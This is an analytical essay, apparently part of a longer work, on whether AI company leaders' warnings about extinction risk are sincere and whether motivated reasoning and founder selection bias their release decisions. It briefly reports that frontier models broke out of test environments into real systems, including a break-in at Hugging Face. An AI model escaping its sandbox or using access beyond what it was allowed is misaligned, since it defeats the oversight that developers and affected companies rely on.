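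Lovely's finding is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. A young company trying to raise money and attract attention might profit from a warning that would only embarrass a household name like Apple. Lovely partly answers this objection by noting that Altman and Amodei grew more cheerful as their companies grew. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Amodei's long essay of October 2024 on the good that AI could do was partly a response to his reputation as a "doomer". If warnings had been bringing in investment, the two had little reason to soften them just as the sums became enormous.

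OpenAI also opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely called the first real attempt in the United States to make AI safety rules binding. That opposition would be odd if the company were trying to frighten legislators into regulating it, though OpenAI may have wanted different rules from those in the bill.

The warnings returned in 2026, and their timing fits both explanations. Both companies were about to ask the public for money, and both had just disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. One possible answer is that they are afraid. They also put their companies at risk by angering a president who has great power over their industry. Rolfes would answer that they took this risk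 for later gain, since the elections might soon change who held power.

### What insiders say in private

Lovely asked an employee at one of the leading companies whether the founders took the risk seriously. The employee had discussed it "in very private settings" with nearly everyone relevant and thought it was usually "quite a genuine concern". One unnamed source is weak evidence, but in September 2026 several people gave similar accounts under their own names.

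Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, researching the first and largest stage of training. When he resigned on September 8, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* includes his statement and two replies from Anthropic staff.

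Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct about the belief, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree".

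These statements differ in how much they reveal about the chief executives. Only Coxon claimed that leaders voice more fear in private than in public, and he named none of them. Hubinger said "we," which may or may not include Amodei, and Marks described a tendency among staff. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, so worry among its senior employees is unsurprising.

Hubinger's reply is nonetheless hard to explain as promotion, because he also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Employees who wanted to flatter their company before a share sale would probably leave that out. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also stressed that Coxon had not called the companies' safety work fake. Coxon complained that the work could not withstand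 the pressure to compete, and that researchers who see the hazards continue because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He was describing people who keep building AI although they sincerely believe it is dangerous.

### Leaders who say less than they believe

Leaders suspected of hyping AI risk also have reasons to understate it, because talk of extinction can bring lawsuits, nervous customers and laws they don't want. Lovely thought fear of regulation was perhaps the strongest of the pressures that had made Altman and Amodei sound more optimistic. According to *Genius Makers*, a book by the reporter Cade Metz that Lovely cited, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

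Altman's statements in 2023 varied with the audience. When he addressed Congress, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and economic effects, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that he did not repeat his 2015 claim about the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Yet he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction in the same month, so one of the two gave an incomplete picture of what he believed.

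A leader can also believe that AI might end humanity and not mind very much. Krueger told the committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humans as the next step in evolution. Lovely reported, citing several sources, that Google's co-founder Larry Page has privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "speciesist". Such a person could give a sincere estimate of the risk and still be a bad judge of whether to take it. For final authority, it therefore also matters whether the leader cares about the outcome, which a percentage does not show.

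Krueger thinks the chief executives are frightened of what they are a few years from building and want something to stop the race. He also thinks that they may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, that they want to make "tons of money", and that they reason that someone else will build AI if they don't. Karpf similarly considers Amodei sincere, though he would not say the same of Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because it did not lead him to delay taking Anthropic public.

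### What a warning is worth as evidence

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that requires so much sacrifice that people without the professed belief would rarely do it. One can quantify the difference by estimating how often people with and without the belief would make the statement or perform the act.

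Suppose that 30 of 100 chief executives would hold back a profitable but dangerous model and the other 70 would release it. Suppose also that 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second issue public warnings about AI, which is 24 and 42 people. If all we know about a leader is that he or she has warned, the chance that the leader would hold the model back is 24 out of 66, or about 36 percent, compared with 30 percent without that information.

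Now suppose that 50 percent of the first group would perform some act that requires a sacrifice, but only 10 percent of the second group would. That gives 15 leaders from the first group and 7 from the second, so a leader who performs the act has a 15 in 22 chance, or about 68 percent, of belonging to the first group. In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *a* the share of the first group who would do something and *b* the share of the second, the new probability is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). For a given *p*, the result depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 4 to 3 for the warning and 5 to 1 for the sacrifice.

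All the figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often either kind of leader warns.

| What the leader does | Share of those who would hold back | Share of those who would not | Chance that this leader would hold back (30% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 80% | 60% | about 36% |
| Issues no warning | 20% | 40% | about 18% |
| Performs the costly act | 50% | 10% | about 68% |
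| Does not perform it | 50% | 90% | about 19% |

The 42 leaders who warn and would release the model anyway are not all liars. Some may accept the replacement argument, and others may persuade themselves when the time comes that this model is fine. Even if an investigation proved that all 66 of the leaders who warn were sincere, the chance that one of them would hold the model back would still be 36 percent. So the evidence from Coxon, Hubinger and Lovely can make sincerity quite likely without being much help in predicting the next release decision.

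In this example, a leader's silence is more informative than a warning. A leader who doesn't warn has about an 18 percent chance of holding back, half that of a leader who does. Public warnings are therefore some reason to prefer a worried leader to an unworried one, but very little reason to trust the worried leader with sole authority.

Repeated warnings add less evidence than they seem to. By the same formula, ten independent warnings would raise the chance that the belief is sincere from 30 percent to about 88 percent, but one person's warnings are not independent. A chief executive who warns once out of fear, for publicity or both will probably warn again for the same reasons.

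### Acts that are harder to fake

*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes costly signals as commitments whose makers will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses if they back down. Other signals involve an immediate loss, as when a person gives up money. A promise that a company can quietly revise involves neither kind of loss. This was one of Karpf's objections to Amodei's proposals, which he expected Anthropic to change if they got in its way.

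Coxon's resignation is a good example of a signal with an immediate cost. He left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He also said that he was leaving the industry altogether, which pays people with his skills extremely well. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still has shares in OpenAI, so he did not give up his whole stake in AI, and if Sacks were right that someone had orchestrated the resignation, the sacrifice might not be real. On balance, the resignation is still strong evidence that Coxon believes what he says. It also makes his report of frightened executives more credible, although the executives themselves did not make that sacrifice.

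Several people have proposed tests of the chief executives' sincerity. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, which would certainly hurt their business. But a leader who sincerely accepts the replacement argument would refuse, so a refusal doesn't prove bad faith. In *An open letter to Dario*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) says he thinks Amodei is sincere and asks him to back a law requiring companies to release the files of any model they offer to the public, so that anyone could run it. Gold admits that this would take real sacrifice. It would also make every such model available to terrorists, which Amodei says he fears. An insincere leader would refuse in order to protect the company's profits, but a sincere one might also refuse for fear of misuse.

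An act is a useful test if many leaders who would hold back a dangerous model would perform it and few others would. Keeping a finished model off the market because of its danger, while rivals sell comparable ones, would qualify. So would supporting a law that hurts the leader's own company more than its competitors, or postponing a share sale because it would add to the pressure to release. Self-binding, or giving others the power to stop or expose the leader later, qualifies if the company can't take that power back. Even sincere leaders have much to lose from these acts, so many would not perform any. That is why, in the table, the chance that a leader would hold back a dangerous model rises by 38 points if the leader performs the act and falls by only 11 if not.

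Each act is weaker evidence of sincere belief if there is another good reason to perform it. OpenAI cited its pause in training as evidence that it takes safety seriously, and the pause did delay its work. But the pause came after the Hugging Face break-in, when lawyers and security staff might have demanded one from any chief executive. Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company exposes it to criticism, but it also looks good before a share sale, and Amodei wants rivals to have to do the same. Karpf doubts that the offer would expose much, because badly paid evaluators with desks at Anthropic would sooner or later apply for jobs there. Suppose 10 percent of leaders with no intention of holding back a dangerous model would perform the act, and a side benefit like these raises that share to 30 percent. Performing the act then raises the estimated chance that a leader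 is sincere from 30 percent to only about 42, slightly more than a warning does.

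## How interest can distort a sincere judgement of risk

A chief executive can mean every public warning and still misjudge the company's next model. Even an executive who fears AI in general has strong reasons to hope that this model is safe, because the company can sell a safe model, while a dangerous one brings delay, lost revenue and perhaps a rival taking the lead. The argument's third premise is that the leader's belief withstands such interests.

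### Wanting a conclusion and believing it

The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda counted any preference about the outcome, so pride in a product or loyalty to colleagues would qualify as well as financial interest.

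Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. The bias enters while they look for support. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember past successes more easily than past failures and conclude, from true memories, that success is likely. Kunda called this an "illusion of objectivity", borrowing the phrase from other psychologists. The person can give reasons for the belief but does not notice that the opposite wish would have brought different reasons to mind.

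The psychologist Thomas Gilovich, whom Moore and Loewenstein (2004) quote in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, described the mechanism as a pair of questions. People ask "Can I believe it?" about a conclusion they want and "Must I believe it?" about one they don't. One decent argument is enough to answer yes to the first, and one remaining doubt is enough to answer no to the second. When the evidence is mixed, people can therefore believe what they hoped to believe without breaking any rule of reasoning they would recognise. When it is overwhelming they often can't, and Kunda stressed that people frequently accept unwelcome conclusions. A leader is unlikely to persuade himself that a model is harmless just after it has broken into another company's computers, so the danger lies in less obvious cases.

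Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion. It also differs from an open trade-off. A chief executive who says "this model adds a small risk of mass death, but I would release it anyway because it will help discover medicines" may be reckless, but colleagues can see the trade-off and object to it. A chief executive engaged in motivated reasoning lowers their estimate of the risk until there seems to be no trade-off.

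Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from bias, since both can produce the same estimate. Exley and Kessler (2019), in *Motivated Errors*, separated them by changing the motive. In experiments with more than 4,200 people, participants with a selfish motive made mistakes that researchers usually attribute to limited attention or poor reasoning. Without that motive, the mistakes vanished or became much rarer. Nobody can run that comparison on a single event. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and the public record does not show whether hope contributed.

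### Two experiments on people who knew their side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested whether people read evidence differently when they know which side they are on. According to lecture slides by the MIT economist David Autor (*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, 2006), pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver who had collided with him. Each person guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000, and named a fair settlement. They then had thirty minutes to settle, and every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

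The experiment varied when the pairs learned who was the motorcyclist and who was the driver. Some learned before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Everyone had a side by the time the bargaining began, so if having something to gain were all that mattered, the two groups should have bargained alike. But the pairs who knew their sides before reading settled less often, and the researchers concluded that biased estimates had caused the failures to settle. Autor noted that after allowing for the gap between the two people's estimates, the timing no longer seemed to matter.

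In an earlier version of the experiment, everyone knew their side from the start. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that people playing the motorcyclist guessed an award $14,527 higher, on average, than people playing the driver, though both sides had read the same pages. The gap was nearly half the actual award. A chief executive also reads test results as a partisan, because they know which result the company needs before the tests begin.

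Participants in such experiments might exaggerate on purpose, as a bargaining tactic. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, removed any reason to do so. In their second experiment, 112 people worked in groups made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter saw. The instructions told them to be as impartial as they could, and they earned extra money if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

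Even then, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, whereas advisers who had only been pretending would have dropped the pretence. Both groups also greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced them. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimate by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, a total of about $1 million, when the actual gap was $7.8 million.

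Some advisers received a share of their client's gains, some hoped for further business, and some got a fixed fee whatever happened, but the researchers found no significant difference between their private estimates. With only 56 advisers spread over six groups, the study could have missed a moderate effect of pay, so it is weak evidence that pay has no effect and better evidence that bias can arise without a financial incentive. A chief executive who took no salary and gave away every share would still be on the company's side, which could bias their judgement of risk.

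The same researchers asked 139 professional auditors to judge five accounting problems with no clear answer. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. That difference is modest, but the auditors had only read a sentence about who was paying them. On a second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the company, the difference was not statistically significant.

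Being assigned a side can quickly bias a person's judgement of a case. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students argue a mock Supreme Court case. In most semesters, they had spent less than an hour with the material. More than half of those arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those arguing against it.

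Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because the slant persists after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to want the conclusion. On that view, the cause may be the mind's habit of making arguments fit together rather than a wish. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, also treat some basic questions in the field as open. For final authority, the practical result is much the same, but worse in one respect, because the bias can outlast the incentive. A chief executive who has spent months telling investors how good a model will be has been acting as its advocate, and may go on reasoning like one when judging it.

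### An ambiguous release decision

A hypothetical company's safety framework requires strong safeguards for any model that gives "substantial" help to a beginner trying to make a biological weapon. Its evaluators can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they give volunteers a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Of the 60 volunteers who use the new model, 20 succeed, compared with 12 of the 60 who use only the internet.

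The model appears to have raised the success rate from 20 to 33 percent, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 2-point loss to a 29-point gain. The model could therefore be useless, or it could more than double a beginner's chances. The chief executive believes that AI could kill millions of people, and continues to believe this throughout.

Interest can distort a sincere judgement of risk by influencing which trials are repeated. Suppose a trial raises an alarm about a model, and a manager suggests running it again because some volunteers had unusual laboratory experience. The suggestion is sensible, but nobody would have made it if the first result had been reassuring. If a dangerous model sets off the alarm in 70 percent of trials, a single trial clears it 30 percent of the time. If the company repeats the trial after every alarm, up to three trials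 in all, and accepts the first reassuring result, it clears the dangerous model 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), even if there is a good scientific reason for each repeat.

The trial's result of 20 against 12 was not statistically significant, but the trial also could not rule out a doubling. Someone asking whether the evidence allows them to believe that the model is safe will find the first fact sufficient, while someone asking whether the evidence requires that belief will notice the second.

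The framework does not say how many points count as "substantial", so the chief executive decides this already knowing that the rise is 13 points. People judge rules differently when the rules apply to them. Medical Xpress (2012) reported a study in which physicians showed motivated bias when assessing policies meant to regulate their own conduct, and financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias.

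Hired testers needed 40 hours to get past the company's filter for dangerous questions. A chief executive who wants to release the model may think that few terrorists would spend that long. One who wants to wait may think that the first person to succeed will post the method online, so others won't need 40 hours.

A company's recruiter might hear that a competitor will release a similar model in two months. If the rumour is true, holding back the company's own model prevents only two months of danger. Fiedler (2023), in *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation*, writes that people tend to form self-serving beliefs about themselves, other people and the situation they are in. A belief that rivals are reckless is especially useful to a company that wants to go ahead, because it can then see its own release as replacing something worse.

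Small distortions at several of these points can add up. Suppose a chief executive stops the release only after judging that the model is dangerous, that the safeguards are inadequate and that rivals' plans do not justify proceeding anyway. A disinterested judge would reach those conclusions with probabilities of, say, 70, 70 and 80 percent. If the judgements are independent, that judge stops the release 39 percent of the time. If interest lowers each probability by 15 points, the figure falls to 20 percent.

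Suppose the company also had Anthropic's rule that reasoning about rivals needs outside consent. If the people approving are disinterested, the third probability returns to 80 percent, but the company still stops the release only 24 percent of the time. The rule reverses less than a quarter of the reduction caused by bias, because the chief executive still makes the other two judgements. The figures are invented, but the same would hold for any company that checks only one of several judgements.

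Launch dates make this distortion worse. Kunda reviewed experiments in which hurried people showed stronger biases. Moore and Loewenstein argue that self-interest tends to work automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate effort, so busy people are less able to correct for their self-interest. They also think professional lapses usually begin with small decisions where the principles are unclear. People then repeat these decisions, partly because stopping would mean admitting that the earlier ones were wrong. If a 13-point rise was not "substantial" this time, it will be awkward to call a 15-point rise substantial next year. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes a related process, "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing.

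All of this can happen without the chief executive worrying any less about AI. They could approve the release and sign a statement about the risk of extinction on the same day, and be sincere in both.

### Reasons to expect less bias

A leader who thinks AI may kill everyone has a stronger reason to be accurate than any experimenter could offer, since the leader would die too. Wanting to be accurate does help. In experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought more carefully and made several common errors less often. In the experiments with advisers, the advisers stood to gain only three dollars for a good estimate, so those experiments may overstate how biased a frightened chief executive would be.

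Larger rewards have not clearly removed the bias either. According to Stark and Milyavsky, participants in Engel and Glockner's *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014) could earn 100 euros for predicting a court's ruling correctly, but they remained biased towards their assigned side. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman argue that immediate and certain incentives sway people more than remote and improbable ones, which is why they doubt that the threat of prosecution keeps auditors honest. It is reasonable to apply their argument to a chief executive, since a launch may be days away and the catastrophe may never happen, but no experiment has tested it with comparable stakes.

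Moore and colleagues note from earlier research that people who must justify themselves to someone whose wishes they know tend to shift towards what that person wants. Having to explain a release to investors who want it could therefore make the chief executive's judgement worse, while explaining it to a panel whose views are unknown could improve it.

Expertise may also protect people against bias. In *Do Judges Hate Speculators?*, 123 lawyers and 247 law students in Germany clearly expected judges to be biased against financial speculators, yet 185 judges showed no such bias when tested. But the judges differed from a chief executive in their training and also had nothing to gain. The auditors had training and an imagined client, and neither their age nor their years of experience affected the results.

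Legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, adds that goals can steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. Experience corrects a bias only if people discover their mistakes. A trial lawyer who loses cases they expected to win might learn from them, or might blame the judge. Chief executives have had no comparable feedback on catastrophic risk, because none has released a series of models that caused catastrophes.

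### People with an interest in danger

Safety researchers and outside critics have interests too. Their jobs, grants and reputations may depend on AI being dangerous, and some have spent years saying that it is. In the advisers' experiment, the people working for the buyer, who gained from a low price, were as biased as anyone and undervalued the company by about $4.2 million.

Repeated trials can also lead an evaluator to overestimate risk. Suppose that a harmless model sets off a false alarm in 20 percent of trials. An evaluator who doubts every reassuring result and runs up to three trials, stopping at the first alarm, will judge the harmless model dangerous 49 percent of the time. This could do serious harm if the model would have helped defend hospitals against cyberattacks. Replacing a chief executive who wants to release with a safety chief who wants to refuse would change the direction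 of the bias without removing it.

Opposite biases may do less harm when a decision takes both into account. The sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The midpoint is $13.7 million, close to the professors' $14 million. In a third experiment with the same company, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million, with a midpoint of $13.9 million. The midpoints came this close because the two sides' biases were similar in size and averaging gave them equal weight. A chief executive with final authority decides how much weight to give the safety team, and may also choose its members.

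Kahan warns against seeing motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with us. The German lawyers and students who expected judges to be biased were wrong. An accusation of bias, even a correct one, does not refute an argument, so if Amodei or Altman publishes a case that a filter is strong enough, critics have to show what is wrong with the case.

A single decision can't prove bias. Spamann explains that when nobody knows the true probability, researchers can detect bias only as a systematic difference between the predictions of people randomly assigned to different sides. The possibility of bias matters most for judgements that outsiders can't check, such as whether a confidential test result was close enough to the threshold to worry about.

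### What has reduced the bias in experiments

Telling people about the bias does not seem to help. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an earlier study in which bargainers who had learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Chief executives who have read about motivated reasoning may be no safer for it. Asking people to be fair has also had little success. Spamann reminded half of one group of students that they were now giving their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer", and detected no effect.

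Making people argue against themselves did work. Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them, after they had read the file and knew their sides, to write down the weaknesses in their own case. Of the pairs who did this, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the pairs who did not. The average gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge's award was $4,676 with the exercise and $21,783 without it. Without having to try to be fair, the students only had to think of evidence they would otherwise have neglected.

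Later results were weaker. Stark and Milyavsky tried a similar instruction on 468 law students at twelve American law schools. It reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the award but not in their views of a fair settlement. They also cite a study in which the method failed with practising lawyers working on real cases. Its researchers suggested that people with more invested in the outcome may resist the method more.

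This suggests that an AI company could try such an exercise on predictions, such as how likely it is that someone gets past a filter within a month. Writing out the reasons to expect a high probability might improve the estimate. Whether that risk is acceptable is closer to a judgement of fairness, on which the exercise had no effect. Anthropic has colleagues criticise each Risk Report, which puts the objections in front of the chief executive, but in the experiment that worked, people had to produce the objections themselves.

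The 1995 experiment suggests forming the judgement before learning one's stake. Kunda similarly reports that accuracy goals reduced bias when people acquired them before seeing the evidence, but had no effect when they acquired them afterwards. A chief executive can't forget owning the company's shares, but the company can settle many questions before anybody knows which answer would be convenient. In the invented example, it could have written down beforehand that a 10-point rise counts as substantial, that all trials count and not only the last, and that a filter must survive 100 hours of attack. The 13-point result and the 40-hour filter would then have stopped the release without any fresh judgement. The company could also give the results to evaluators who don't know which model produced them or what depends on the answer.

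Rules written in advance can become outdated. Evaluators learn more about their tests as they use them, so a threshold that looked sensible in January may be plainly wrong by June. Anthropic moved away from most of its fixed levels in February 2026. Somebody has to be able to correct a bad threshold, but a chief executive who changes one just after a model has crossed it may not be able to tell whether the reason is good or merely convenient.

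## Who comes to lead an AI company

A chief executive who distrusts their own judgement might set a threshold in advance and not revise it, but such people may rarely reach the job. The argument's fourth premise is that the route to the job does not favour people biased towards building. This premise can fail even if everyone starts out sincere, because if people who doubt themselves drop out along the way, those who reach the job will be too confident on average.

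### Companies founded out of fear of one another

In 2010 Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind to build a machine that could do anything a human brain can. Yudkowsky, who now opposes such projects, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm became the first major backer. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that the founders believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely fit to protect the world. When large companies began bidding for AI researchers, Hassabis decided he had to sell. He chose Google over a higher offer from Facebook because Google agreed to an independent board to oversee DeepMind's most powerful technology.

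OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that sale. Musk had invested in DeepMind and was unhappy to see it go to Google. He thought Google's co-founder, Larry Page, did not care about safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk, testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, traced the company's origin to Page calling him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. That quarrel took place at a party in July 2015, but emails released in the case show that the idea was older. In May, Altman had written to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

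Within two years of OpenAI's founding, two of its founders feared how much power a third, Musk, could gain. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create a dictatorship with human-level AI, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk do the same. Musk had said he did not want to control the final system, but Sutskever replied that "you've shown to us that absolute control is extremely important to you". Musk left the board in February 2018.

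The emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another, since they wrote them years before the lawsuit, though both sides had an interest in which ones became public. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

By 2020 some colleagues distrusted Altman. Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, thought a deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and others asked the board to push Altman out, and left to found Anthropic when they failed. Amodei has since said that he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the founders had also fought over power and credit.

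In March 2023 Musk signed the pause letter, which warned that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (Fortune, 2023). In July he launched xAI, his second AI company. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would "grow an AI in a good way", NBC San Diego reported. Sutskever helped lead the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 and left OpenAI the next year to start Safe Superintelligence, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026).

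Each of these founders may have been right about the person they feared. But people who shared the worry about AI and had worked closely together repeatedly concluded that they could not trust one another with control of it. They usually responded by starting another company, which gave later founders another rival to fear.

### What the route selects for

Very few of the many people who worry about AI run a leading laboratory. Those who do have passed at least four filters, and each is easier to pass for people who trust their own judgement.

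A founder has to believe that AI will be very powerful. When DeepMind started, half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain, and few people were interested. Anyone who staked a career on the idea was going against most experts, and turned out to be right. That is a sound reason to trust one's own judgment on the next question, but it may also lead a person to discount experts who say that a particular model is unsafe.

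Founders must also believe that they should be among the people building AI. The same fear of AI can lead people to join the race or stay out of it, and the difference is often how careful they think they would be. Jensen Huang accused Amodei of believing that only he could build AI safely, which Amodei called "an outrageous lie", according to The Decoder. Amodei is right that founding Anthropic did not require that belief, but it did require him to think that the world would be better with Anthropic in it.

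Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who also funds work on AI safety, has said that outside AI almost nobody worries that a start-up might do more harm than good. He thinks founders who are unsure find it harder to raise money. OpenAI's emails show how much it mattered to appear certain. In November 2015 Elon Musk told Greg Brockman that they had to announce far more than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. They announced $1 billion, of which Musk eventually gave about $38 million, according to R&D World.

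Finally, the leader has to keep the job. Altman survived the attempt to remove him that Amodei joined and the one in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired him but reinstated him within five days under pressure from investors and from employees who threatened to leave with him. In the 2017 email, Sutskever had told Altman that he did not understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive, and that the reasons Altman gave had changed. People who care less about being in charge tend to lose contests like these. A chief executive who often held products back would also give investors a reason to look for another.

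Small advantages at each filter multiply. If worried people divide evenly into the self-assured and the self-doubting, and the self-assured are twice as likely to pass each filter, they will outnumber the self-doubting 16 to 1 after four filters. Nobody has measured the real advantage, and it could be close to zero at some filters. The calculation does not depend on whether the leaders mean their warnings.

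### The unilateralist's curse

Selection can distort the outcome even if no individual is overconfident. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a project that any one of several people can start and that will affect everybody. Each person cares only about the common good, and their estimates of the project's value are right on average. The project still goes ahead too often, because the person who starts it tends to be the one who most overrates it. Similarly, the highest bidder at an auction has often guessed too high and pays more than the item is worth.

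Suppose that building a new AI company is worth −1 to the world, where anything above zero is good. Each judge's estimate is the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge builds the company if the estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and happens about 16 percent of the time.

If five people judge separately, and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build the company, the chance that all five decline is 0.84^5, or about 42 percent. The chance that at least one builds it is therefore about 58 percent. With two people that chance is 29 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. In general, if each of *N* people judges separately and has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

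Errors larger than +1 average about +1.5, so those who go ahead put the company's value at about +0.5 on average, while those who decline put it at about −1.3. The person who builds the harmful company has weighed the matter honestly, without greed or disregard for the danger, and found a modest benefit. They could not tell from their own reasoning that their estimate was much too high.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is worth the same whoever undertakes it. AI founders would object that the value of building AI depends on who builds it. Each founder would then have to estimate the value of their own company building it, but people who overrate their own company are still more likely to found one.

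### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should be less willing to act alone. People can pool their evidence and try to agree. If they can't talk, each can ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, which usually leads them to require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, four judges do best if each acts only on an estimate above 1. The chance that any of them starts a project worth −1 then falls from about 50 percent to 9 percent, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time.

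They can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide. If the five judges in the example take a majority vote, they build the harmful company only 3 percent of the time. Scientists have deferred to one another in this way. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

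The 3 percent figure depends on the judges making independent mistakes. If they have learned from the same people and read the same evidence, they are likely to be wrong together. The table shows the example's results when all five judges share some or all of the variance in their errors.

| Share of the error that the judges have in common | At least one of five builds | Majority of five in favour |
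|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
| Half | 41% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

Shared evidence makes the unilateralist's curse milder, because fewer people differ enough to act alone. It also makes agreement less reassuring. If five judges make all the same errors, their vote is no better than one person's opinion. The founders of the AI companies have a great deal in common. Hassabis warned Musk that machines might follow humanity to Mars, Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from there. If they all agree that a careful company should race, their agreement is much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. A check on a chief executive is therefore more useful if it comes from someone who reached their views in a different way.

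Giving the decision to one person does not in itself cause the curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a group could escape it by always letting its tallest member decide, since height has nothing to do with optimism. The harmful company would then go ahead 16 percent of the time. A founder, unlike the tallest member, got the job partly through optimism. If a founder overrated the company by 1.5, and half of this optimism carries over to a later decision about a model whose release is worth −1, the founder will approve the release about 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a judge picked at random.

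The curse also applies to vetoes. If any of five people can block a release that is worth +1, at least one will wrongly block it 58 percent of the time. Requiring each of many people to consent would make a company too cautious, just as letting any of them act alone makes the field too reckless.

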